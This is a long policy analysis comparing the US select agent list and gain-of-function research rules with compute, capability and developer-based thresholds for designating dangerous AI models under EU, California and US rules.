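# Designation lists for dangerous AI models: how to define, revise and contest them, with lessons from the control of dangerous pathogens

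## What a designation list is, for pathogens and for AI models

A designation list is an official list of things dangerous enough that people who hold them have special duties, typically to register them, guard them and report their loss. The United States has kept such a list for disease-causing microbes and toxins since the 1990s. More recently, governments and AI companies have begun to single out AI models in a similar way, arguing that the most capable ones could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

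Some lists designate things by name, as the American pathogen list does with smallpox virus. Others use a definition, as AI rules mostly do, and the duties apply to anything that meets it, even if no official has named it.

A designation list has six parts: the class of items it covers, criteria for which properties of those items matter, a threshold for how much of a property is enough, someone with the authority to decide, duties that follow from the decision, and a rule for reviewing the list. One part can fail even when the others are sound. Good criteria are of little use if nobody revisits them when treatments for a disease improve, and a precise threshold can be set on the wrong property. Regulators often have to settle for a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure but tracks the danger only loosely.

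### The US select agent list

American law calls the listed microbes and toxins "select agents". The list began with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, in which Congress told the Secretary of Health and Human Services to list every biological agent with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety", and allowed 120 days for final rules. The section's findings mention possession as well as transfer, but its listing provisions regulated only transfers, so a laboratory that kept anthrax and never shipped it had no duty under them. Congress also set no date for reviewing the list.

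The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. *Regulation of Select Agents and Toxins in the U.S* (Bane, 2015), a timeline by an official of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists the Patriot Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 directly after the attacks. The Bioterrorism Act repealed the 1996 listing provisions and replaced them with stronger ones. One part of it, the *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002), created a parallel list at the Department of Agriculture for threats to animals and plants.

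The human-health provisions now stand in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. They cover possession and use as well as transfer, and require the Secretary to review and republish the list at least every two years. An individual who breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000, and an institution up to $500,000. In deciding whether to list an agent, the Secretary must consider:

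- the effect of exposure on human health
- how contagious the agent is, and by what routes it reaches people
- whether drugs and vaccines exist, and how well they work
- any other criteria the Secretary thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has broken these criteria down into fifteen narrower factors, given in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), which records the most recent full revision of the list. The factors include the case fatality rate, the agent's stability in the air, the ease of producing it, the ease of altering its genes and the burden an outbreak would put on hospitals. The statute sets no weights or passing score, so the threshold for microbes is a judgement that the threat could be "severe".

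Severity here refers to the potential for misuse, so a deadly disease may not qualify. In its *Biennial Review and Republication of the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the Agriculture Department's half of the programme, judged African horse sickness an unlikely weapon because, although it kills horses, only insects spread it. Since 2018 the agricultural statute, unlike the human-health statute, has also required the Secretary of Agriculture to consider whether listing an agent would substantially harm research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off.

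Toxins do have numerical thresholds. Under *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, a principal investigator can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin before the full rules apply. In the 2024 revision, HHS raised the limit for short paralytic conotoxins, a group of snail toxins, from 100 to 200 milligrams because Department of Homeland Security models of inhalation and ingestion attacks showed them to be about as lethal as toxins with much higher limits. The regulation sets no minimum amount for microbes, which multiply.

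The list also needed rules for borderline cases. Genetically modified versions of a listed agent count as the agent, and so does genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Dead microbes and microbes still in their natural surroundings do not count. A laboratory can apply to have a weakened strain excluded, but the exclusion ends if someone restores the strain's virulence.

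CDC and APHIS run the list together as the Federal Select Agent Program. CDC handles agents that threaten people, APHIS handles those that threaten animals or plants, and they share responsibility for "overlap" agents, such as anthrax, that threaten both people and animals. In July 2024 the programme had 236 registered entities: 84 academic, 67 state, 42 commercial, 30 federal and 13 private. By the end of that year it had 230, according to its annual report, and 8,902 people had approval to work with the agents.

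To register, a laboratory must list the agents it wants to hold, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. It must also appoint a Responsible Official, who answers for compliance. The FBI checks each person against criminal, immigration and security databases, and inspectors visit the site before the programme issues a certificate. The certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. The laboratory needs approval before making any change, even using a new room, and before each transfer of an agent to another laboratory. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2014) has sections on continuing duties that include security, biosafety, restricted experiments, incident response, training, records, inspections, and notification of theft, loss or release. HHS estimates that registering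 takes 12 hours of work a week for eight months.

For more than its first decade, the programme had no formal way to treat smallpox virus more strictly than an obscure toxin. President Obama addressed this in *Executive Order 13546* (2010). According to the order, the rules lacked clearly defined security measures graded by risk, but the cost and complexity of complying with them might also discourage legitimate research. The order called for a top tier, Tier 1, for the agents that carry "the greatest risk of deliberate misuse" and could do the most damage, whether by killing many people or by crippling the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. It also asked the two departments to consider shortening the rest of the list.

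To decide what belonged in Tier 1, a panel of federal experts used 20 criteria to score all 82 agents and toxins then listed (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011). The final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (HHS, October 2012), required laboratories with Tier 1 agents to assess staff before giving them access, to keep monitoring them afterwards, and to meet new security requirements. Of the 44 entries on the two HHS lists in August 2026, 13 are Tier 1, including the agents that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the Ebola viruses. Even so, just over half of all registered entities (119 of 230) held a Tier 1 registration at the end of 2024.

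The select agent list mostly governs who may hold which agents. Separate federal policies on dual-use research, the first from 2012, cover certain kinds of experiments.

### Three ways of designating AI models

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by running the model over huge quantities of text and other data. This process is called training, and *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a model's best performance, for example by improving the instructions, supplying software tools or allowing many attempts. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model, or publish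 them as an *open-weight* model that anyone can download and run.

**Compute thresholds in law.** A legislature or regulator picks a quantity of training compute, and extra duties apply to any model trained with more. The EU AI Act uses such a threshold in designating general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These thresholds are practical because compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. But compute is a proxy, since it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts. The respondents disagreed about how large a role compute should play, but widely agreed that it should not alone determine whether a model poses unacceptable risk.

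**Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks.** The company that builds the model writes this kind of list. It describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic, for instance, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published frameworks as of December 2025 and that nine of them had set capability thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, the company's main duties are to protect the weights from theft and prevent misuse of the released model. Most frameworks also name conditions under which the company would halt deployment or development. The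 frameworks were voluntary at first, but law has started to require them. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and explain in it how they define and assess their thresholds.

**Government designation by capability test.** A public authority can also designate a particular model based on what that model does in tests. The US example is the "covered frontier model", a category that Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Of the three forms, this is the most similar to the select agent list, because the government judges the item by its dangerous properties instead of relying on a measure of size or the developer's judgment.

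### The case for comparing them

Pathogens and AI models have little in common as objects, but the people who regulate them face similar problems. Congress wrote in 1996 that dangerous agents needed control and that legitimate users should keep their access "for clinical and research purposes". Anyone deciding which AI models to control has the same two aims, because a model that could help an attacker find a software flaw can also help a defender find it. In both fields, officials must act on expert judgement about harms that have seldom or never happened, and must decide what to do when that judgement goes out of date.

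Biological weapons are among the most common concerns in company frameworks, and some of the thresholds rely directly on official classifications of pathogens. OpenAI sets its highest biological threshold at a model that can either enable an expert to develop a new threat "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent" or, once connected to laboratory equipment, carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human help. Part of that definition therefore depends on which threats a government regulates.

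A listed pathogen can change while its name stays the same, a problem that people often think is unique to software. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Security of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2010) warned that natural variation and deliberate genetic modification make it unclear what any list of names covers. One commenter on the 2024 revision told HHS that a list was no longer adequate for engineered and unknown agents, and urged a tiered programme based on risk. HHS answered that the statute requires it to keep a list, but that it might consider more tiers at the next review.

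Experience with pathogen lists is most useful for questions about institutions, such as how long a review takes, who asks for an entry to be removed, and how much a duty burdens the people who must comply with it. It is a much weaker guide when the answer depends on the physical nature of the listed thing.

### Where pathogens and models differ

Pathogens change slowly. When HHS moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 in December 2024, it could reasonably cite papers from 2007 and 2008 on the severity and lasting effects of the illness. The conditions around a pathogen change more, as doctors gain treatments, farmers change how they keep animals and laboratories learn new techniques. A two-year review cycle suits this pace. The revision that HHS finished in December 2024 had begun with a public notice in March 2020, but even a review that late may do limited damage.

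The best AI models are overtaken within months. In an early case from METR's survey, OpenAI judged that its o1-preview model, released in September 2024, could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. By February 2025, it considered another of its systems, deep research, to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create them. The pathogen revision took four years and nine months, which would be long enough for many such steps.

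This speed makes lists outdated in two ways. A list of named models soon omits the most capable ones. A fixed threshold covers more new models every year, until it includes ones that nobody considers exceptional any more. The wording of a threshold can make this better or worse. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If it had used "tools now available" instead, each new release would have raised the baseline for the next, and a model could have passed as harmless because its predecessor was already dangerous.

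Model weights are also easier to copy than pathogens. To pass on a select agent, someone has to grow it, pack it and ship it, and the programme can monitor this. It approved 231 transfers in 2024 and received nine reports of losses and none of thefts. A laboratory that leaves the programme must document that it has destroyed its stocks or sent them to another registered laboratory. Model weights are a computer file, which takes almost no effort to copy. A developer can control them while it keeps them on its own machines, which is why eleven of the twelve company frameworks deal with the security of weights. A designation that comes after an open-weight release can bind the developer and perhaps large commercial users, but it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

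The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because pathogens also exist in nature. Laboratories sent the programme 1,484 notices in 2024 that they had identified a select agent or toxin in a specimen, and the Brucella bacteria, which were on the list until January 2025, are endemic worldwide. HHS also concedes that making dangerous agents synthetically is becoming less difficult. A frontier model, however, exists only because an organisation decided to train it, so there is a period at the start when control could be complete.

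Pathogens and AI models also differ in who holds them. Pathogen rules apply to more than two hundred institutions, mostly universities and public bodies, which did not create organisms such as the anthrax bacterium. A handful of firms make the leading AI models. A regulator can know all of them, which makes rules easier to apply and quicker to change. But the firm that owns a model usually also knows most about it, runs many of the tests and loses money if the result is bad. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. A microbiologist who wants Brucella off the list also has an interest in the outcome, but other laboratories can study the same bacterium and publish what they find. Outsiders can test a closed model only on its owner's terms, unless a law gives them more access.

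Finally, the tests for AI models are new. A virologist can report what share of the people who caught Nipah virus died (an estimated 40 to 100 percent) and how many infectious particles start an infection. Those ranges are wide, but they describe harm that has occurred, in units that the whole field accepts. The first company framework for AI dates only from September 2023, and testers have to infer danger from benchmark scores, from trials that compare novices working with and without a model, and from experts' opinions of its answers. The survey respondents named the limits of such evaluations, and the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk, among the main obstacles to using thresholds. Their answers date from autumn 2024, but practice will not remove one source of the difficulty, which is that a test shows only what a model did for those testers, with that much elicitation. If someone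 later finds a better way to prompt the model or gives it better tools, it can cross a threshold that it stayed below in earlier tests, even though its parameters have not changed.

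## Choosing what the list names: organisms, models, outcomes or developers

Officials have to decide what kind of thing the list will contain before they can set a threshold or run a test. For pathogens, the obvious unit is the organism. A laboratory manager can look up its name, an inspector can check a freezer for it, and neither has to predict anything. The equivalent for AI is the model, meaning one particular set of parameters. A model has a known developer and usually a release date, so a regulator can attach duties to it before many people use it.

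A rule can also name outcomes, such as making a virus spread more easily, and apply to any organism altered in that way, so that it covers hazards that have no name yet. Or it can name the organisations that do the work. Much of banking law takes this approach, which suits a field where products change faster than the firms that make them.

Since 2004, American policy on dual-use research (legitimate research whose results someone could misuse) has moved between naming organisms and naming outcomes, so there is some experience with both approaches.

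### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The policy began with a list of experimental outcomes. In 2004 a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) recounts that the Fink report recommended ways to review "experiments of concern". The Fink report named seven kinds, including making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen more transmissible and turning a harmless microbe into a virulent one. A list of dangerous organisms could not have covered the last of these, because the microbe is harmless before the experiment.

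The government did not make this a general policy until a dispute over bird flu. In 2011, American-funded research groups in Rotterdam and Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 virus that could pass between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. A federal advisory board asked the journals to withhold the methods, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* records that, because of the controversy, H5N1 researchers voluntarily halted their work until January 2013.

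Highly pathogenic bird flu was already a select agent at the time. Listing it controlled who could hold the virus, but the programme's short set of restricted experiments did not include the dangerous step of making a virus more transmissible.

The policy that followed in March 2012 combined the two units. It applied only if a project used one of 15 named agents and was likely to produce one of seven effects, which resembled the Fink committee's experiments. Reviewers then judged whether the work was dual-use research of concern (DURC). A companion policy in 2014 gave universities their own part in the review. Anyone who worked with any other agent knew at once that the policy did not apply, which kept the burden small. But the list also left large gaps, since it included no coronavirus.

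In 2017, after a three-year pause in federal funding for some of the riskiest experiments, the government added a framework for enhanced "potential pandemic pathogens". It covered pathogens likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent, rather than a list of named pathogens. Covid showed a problem with requiring both. The disease kills a small share of the people it infects but is so contagious that it still did enormous damage, and federal advisers proposed extending review to pathogens without a high fatality rate (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

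The next revision, in May 2024, extended DURC review from the 15 agents to all select agents and some other high-risk pathogens, and lowered the severity of disease that a pathogen had to cause to count as a pandemic pathogen. It also referred to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead of using the popular term "gain of function" because, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explained, the older term was somewhat vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, a definition that covers a great deal of ordinary biology.

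The revision widened review, but by less than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) noted that the revision newly addressed plants and animals and called for strict scrutiny of attempts to recreate extinct pathogens. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave it an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance.

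The people who would have had to apply the policy were less happy with it. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days to discuss it. Participants complained of undefined terms and missing guidance from funders, and expected universities to interpret the same sentence differently. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". The organisers chose whom to invite, so we can't tell how common such complaints were, but they show that keeping a list of organisms had not made the policy clear.

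The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement took more than a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared for the 2024 rules. The order introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" and defined it by effects on the pathogen and on society.

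### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on the 28th, describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Work falls into that category if it passes two tests. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

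- making a biological agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life
- disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
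- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

These are close to the seven effects listed in 2012. The main change is that the 15 agents were removed and almost nothing replaced them. The policy defines a biological agent as any microbe that can harm a living thing or spoil food, which includes bread mould.

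Nearly all the narrowing therefore depends on the second test, whether the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Releasing hazardous information can also count. A footnote tells reviewers to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm.

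A second category, potential DGOF research, is not banned outright. It covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and meets the same test of consequences. Agencies can fund this work after a new independent board has reviewed it and made a recommendation. The board is meant to check that the project will not become prohibited research, and the scientist's plan has to include changes to the experiment that prevent this.

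So whether a project is banned or reviewed depends on whether it carries a "substantial risk" of an outcome or "could potentially" produce it, and the policy defines neither phrase. Suppose a team grows an influenza virus alongside an antibody to see whether the virus can escape it. One reviewer could decide that the team is seeking a prohibited outcome, and another that it is running a test that might produce one. If both think a virus that escaped the antibody could seriously harm society, the first would refuse funding and the second would send the project to the board.

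Scientists have to make this classification themselves, in writing, before they apply for a grant. If a funded project turns out to be DGOF research, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise it, they can lose their grant and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy mostly exempts purely computational work. A scientist can use software to design a new virus, or build the software, unless the project involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed organism in a laboratory. This boundary is clear, but it leaves a finished design for a dangerous virus outside the policy until someone proposes to make it. OSTP must also convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring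 AI dangers* notes, however, that the policy does not prohibit the use of AI in hazardous biology.

The policy still uses a list. It orders officials to compile a list of foreign entities of concern, requires a review of that list at least once a year, and bars funding for research that involves those entities. It leaves the select agent regulations unchanged, so the United States now controls possession by naming organisms, and federal funding by naming outcomes and foreign institutions.

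### Vagueness against unlisted hazards

Lipsitch was more doubtful about this policy than about the one he had graded two years earlier. He said the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a Science report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF "ambiguous as written" and complained of broad definitions backed by a heavy penalty.

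Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the full Science report, cites Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, as saying that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. Better drafting cannot remove this difficulty, because scientists must forecast their results to follow a rule about outcomes, whereas they can follow a rule about organisms by knowing what is in the freezer.

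Some early decisions suggest that the forecasts can be too cautious. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. NIH made those decisions under the executive order, whose wording experts had also called vague and overly broad, so the pauses don't directly test the 2026 text. But under NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the work stays paused until the agency has written its own requirements. The policy itself gives inconsistent deadlines for agencies' guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another.

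The policy's defenders argue that a list is always incomplete. HHS praised the new approach for considering the consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens". Mirror organisms are the clearest example, since nobody has made one and there is no species name to list. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) gives another example, novel viruses, which scientists have recently shown AI can help produce. Officials revise the list every two years at best, so a virus created since the last revision would not be on it.

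Both sides have a point, and a rule can combine their approaches. The 2024 policy named many organisms and also had a general category for enhanced pandemic pathogens, named or not. The 2026 policy could have kept such a list as a presumption, with work on listed agents going to review automatically and work on others only if it met a stricter test. That would have helped the tuberculosis researchers, provided officials kept tuberculosis off the list. It would not have helped someone working on an unlisted virus who could not tell what an experiment would produce.

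### How names fail

The select agent list still identifies agents by name because the statute requires a list. HHS gave that reason to a commenter who asked for a risk-based programme instead. The same commenter wanted the programme to consider how easily an agent spreads as well as how sick it makes people, and HHS replied that the programme already did. Another commenter asked why the list omitted H2N2, the influenza subtype that caused the 1957 pandemic, and HHS promised only to keep assessing the list.

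Even when officials agree about which organism is dangerous, they can have trouble naming it on a list. Monkeypox virus has two main variants, or clades. Clade I is the more dangerous, and since 2012 HHS has excluded the other, now called clade II, from the rules. In January 2024 HHS proposed changing the entry from "monkeypox virus" to "Mpox virus (clade I)". But the World Health Organization had renamed only the disease, not the virus. More importantly, the tests that laboratories commonly used could not distinguish the clades. During the 2022 outbreak the programme had told laboratories to treat a sample of unknown clade as a select agent. Under the narrower name, it would have been much harder to determine whether such a sample was covered.

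HHS kept the broad name and the exclusion for clade II, so the entry covers everything that an ordinary test can identify as monkeypox virus, and a laboratory that wants to use the exclusion has to show that it applies. HHS could not have enforced a narrower name that depended on distinctions the available tests couldn't make.

Another update nearly ended an exemption by accident. The regulations excluded the South American type of eastern equine encephalitis virus under a name that virologists no longer used. HHS proposed to delete the outdated exclusion without adding the new name, Madariaga virus. Two commenters asked whether the virus would still be exempt, and HHS confirmed in the final rule that it is.

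HHS changed its Ebola entry from the name of a virus to the name of a genus, Ebolavirus, to follow the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses. One commenter wanted the entry to cover any strain similar enough to the genus, natural or artificial. HHS declined to add this, but noted that the rules apply to any virus classified as a member. Taxonomists therefore help decide what the list covers, although they group viruses by ancestry and have no duty to consider weapons. They also revise names. The committee had already renamed the genus Orthoebolavirus in 2023, more than a year before HHS adopted the older name. HHS now posts current names on the programme's website so that it does not need a new regulation for each change.

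HHS agreed that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin do not themselves meet the Tier 1 standard, although the toxin does. It left the bacteria in Tier 1 anyway because laboratories would have struggled to apply one set of rules to the bacteria and another to the toxin.

*Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, a 2010 National Research Council report, concluded that scientists could not reliably predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous, and would not be able to in the near future, because the danger comes from many genes acting together in a particular host. Sequences could still settle whether a sample belonged with an agent already on the list, which would make the names on the list more precise without replacing them. The report's forecast is now sixteen years old, and AI-designed viruses suggest that the link between sequence and function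 is becoming easier to learn. But designing one virus that works is a different task from judging the danger of any sequence a laboratory might submit.

### When an altered model counts as a new one

A rule can also select things by how they were made. NIH's current biosafety guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they can apply to an altered laboratory bacterium but do not apply to an unmodified pathogen. A draft that NIH (2026) released for comment in August would cover biohazards in general, including natural pathogens that cause human disease. Compute thresholds for AI resemble the current guidelines because they select models by the amount of computation used to train them.

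Whatever the threshold, a rule about models needs a way to tell one model from another. Developers usually start from an existing model. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or distil it (train a second, usually smaller model to imitate its answers). They may also leave its parameters unchanged and let it run code, search the web or spend longer on each problem.

A fine-tuned model's parameters usually stay close to its parent's, so an investigator with both files could often establish the relationship, much as a virologist can match a strain to its species. A distilled model can differ in size and design from the model it was trained to imitate, and need not share any parameters with it. Re-equipping a model leaves its file unchanged.

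Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission called this figure indicative. The original developer's later versions count as the same model if they come from the same large training run, so the developer cannot escape a designation by releasing such an update.

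The Commission's one-third threshold spares the thousands of firms that make small adjustments, but the compute used in a modification is only a proxy for its danger. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. Training away the model's refusals to help with weapons takes a tiny fraction of that, so the most worrying kind of modification would not count as creating a new model. California's Senate Bill 53 adds the compute used for any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. It also requires a new report when a large developer releases a substantially modified frontier model, but does not define "substantially". Neither approach covers a model that becomes more capable because someone gave it better tools.

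The monkeypox decision suggests one way to handle derivatives. A regulator could presume that a designation covers every version of a model, and let a developer apply to have a weaker version excluded. This seems workable for fine-tuned models, but it would be much harder for distilled ones, because the regulator would first have to find out where the training data came from.

### Regulating developers instead

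In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined OSTP, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argue that regulators should stop trying to draw these boundaries and make duties depend on the company instead. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

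Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that every way of singling out dangerous models is flawed. Training compute is becoming a weaker proxy for danger. Dangerous properties would be a better target in principle, but researchers disagree about how to measure them, and these properties may first appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. If finding such a property brought new legal duties, developers would also have a reason not to look for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to produce knowledge about these risks, so they object to a rule that takes effect only once that knowledge exists.

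They also argue that some of the danger does not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a rival state build its own powerful system, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety controls. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a capable agent that doesn't know how to create a biological threat and a weaker model that does. If regulators assessed each model separately, they could designate neither.

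Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI to banks rather than drugs, because a widely used system needs constant monitoring and a flaw in one of a company's models can spread to others. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as an institution because mismanagement can make its products risky overnight.

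Their proposal does not depend on what counts as a new model. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. This avoids having to define a new model, but somebody still has to decide which increases are substantial, and initially that would be the company. The line between DGOF and potential DGOF research is a problem for the same reason.

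Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that corporate, labour and banking law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well below the spending limit. They maintain that the leading firms would still need special rules, but write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else.

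That concession matters a good deal for a list meant to stop the worst misuse, because distillation lets a small firm acquire some of a large firm's capability without its budget, and a duty on the original developer does not bind someone else who downloads and alters its open-weight model. The 2026 policy leaves a similar gap in biology. It requires institutions that take federal money to assess all their life-science research, including privately funded projects, but can only encourage other institutions to do so. According to its first footnote, stopping all DGOF research would need new legislation.

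Spending is also a proxy, and a cruder one than compute for judging a particular model. It suits duties that concern the whole company, such as guarding secrets, vetting staff and reporting what it finds. A cloud provider cannot use it to decide which model to withhold from a customer, and a government cannot use it to decide which model to test before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for mixed rules, in which training one large enough model brings the whole company under supervision. California's Senate Bill 53 is close to this. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it places fuller duties on those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The revenue test spares small companies the fuller duties, but the state still has to decide which operations count towards the 10^26.

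## Using training compute as the threshold

California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the EU's of 10^25 both measure training compute. Legislators could have used a model's parameter count, amount of training data or test scores instead. They chose compute mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check the estimate, and a high enough threshold exempts small developers.

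### Why legislators count operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a short formula for a typical large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in training. The developer chooses P and D before training starts. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

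An outsider who knows neither number can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks. A cloud company that rents out the chips has much of this information in its records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives this kind of outside verification as one reason to prefer compute to other measures.

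Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before there is a model to test. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects developers to make their estimate before the main training run. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that the duty to notify should begin when a developer commits resources to that run, but wanted clearer guidance on how certain the developer has to be.

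A compute figure is harder to dispute than a test score, but it isn't exact. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25. The figure also depends on which computation counts. The Commission's guidelines include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples that the developer throws away. They leave out evaluations, failed research and the training of any parent model from which the developer distils the new one.

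Training a model with 10^25 floating-point operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours on H100s. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $11 million before staff and failed runs, which is more than most universities and start-ups will spend on one model. A threshold at this level therefore leaves out most of their models, but this protection weakens as computation gets cheaper.

### The figures in late 2026

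| Training compute | Rule | Status | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guidelines, July 2025 | In use, as an indication | Duties for general-purpose models: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | No longer in force | Reports to the Commerce Department |
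| 10^25 | EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | No longer in force | Reports to the Commerce Department |
| 10^26 | California's Senate Bill 53 | In force | Reports on new models and serious incidents; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
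| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties for large developers |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was meant to simplify the AI Act, amended it in July 2026 but did not change the compute threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still sets it at 10^25. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

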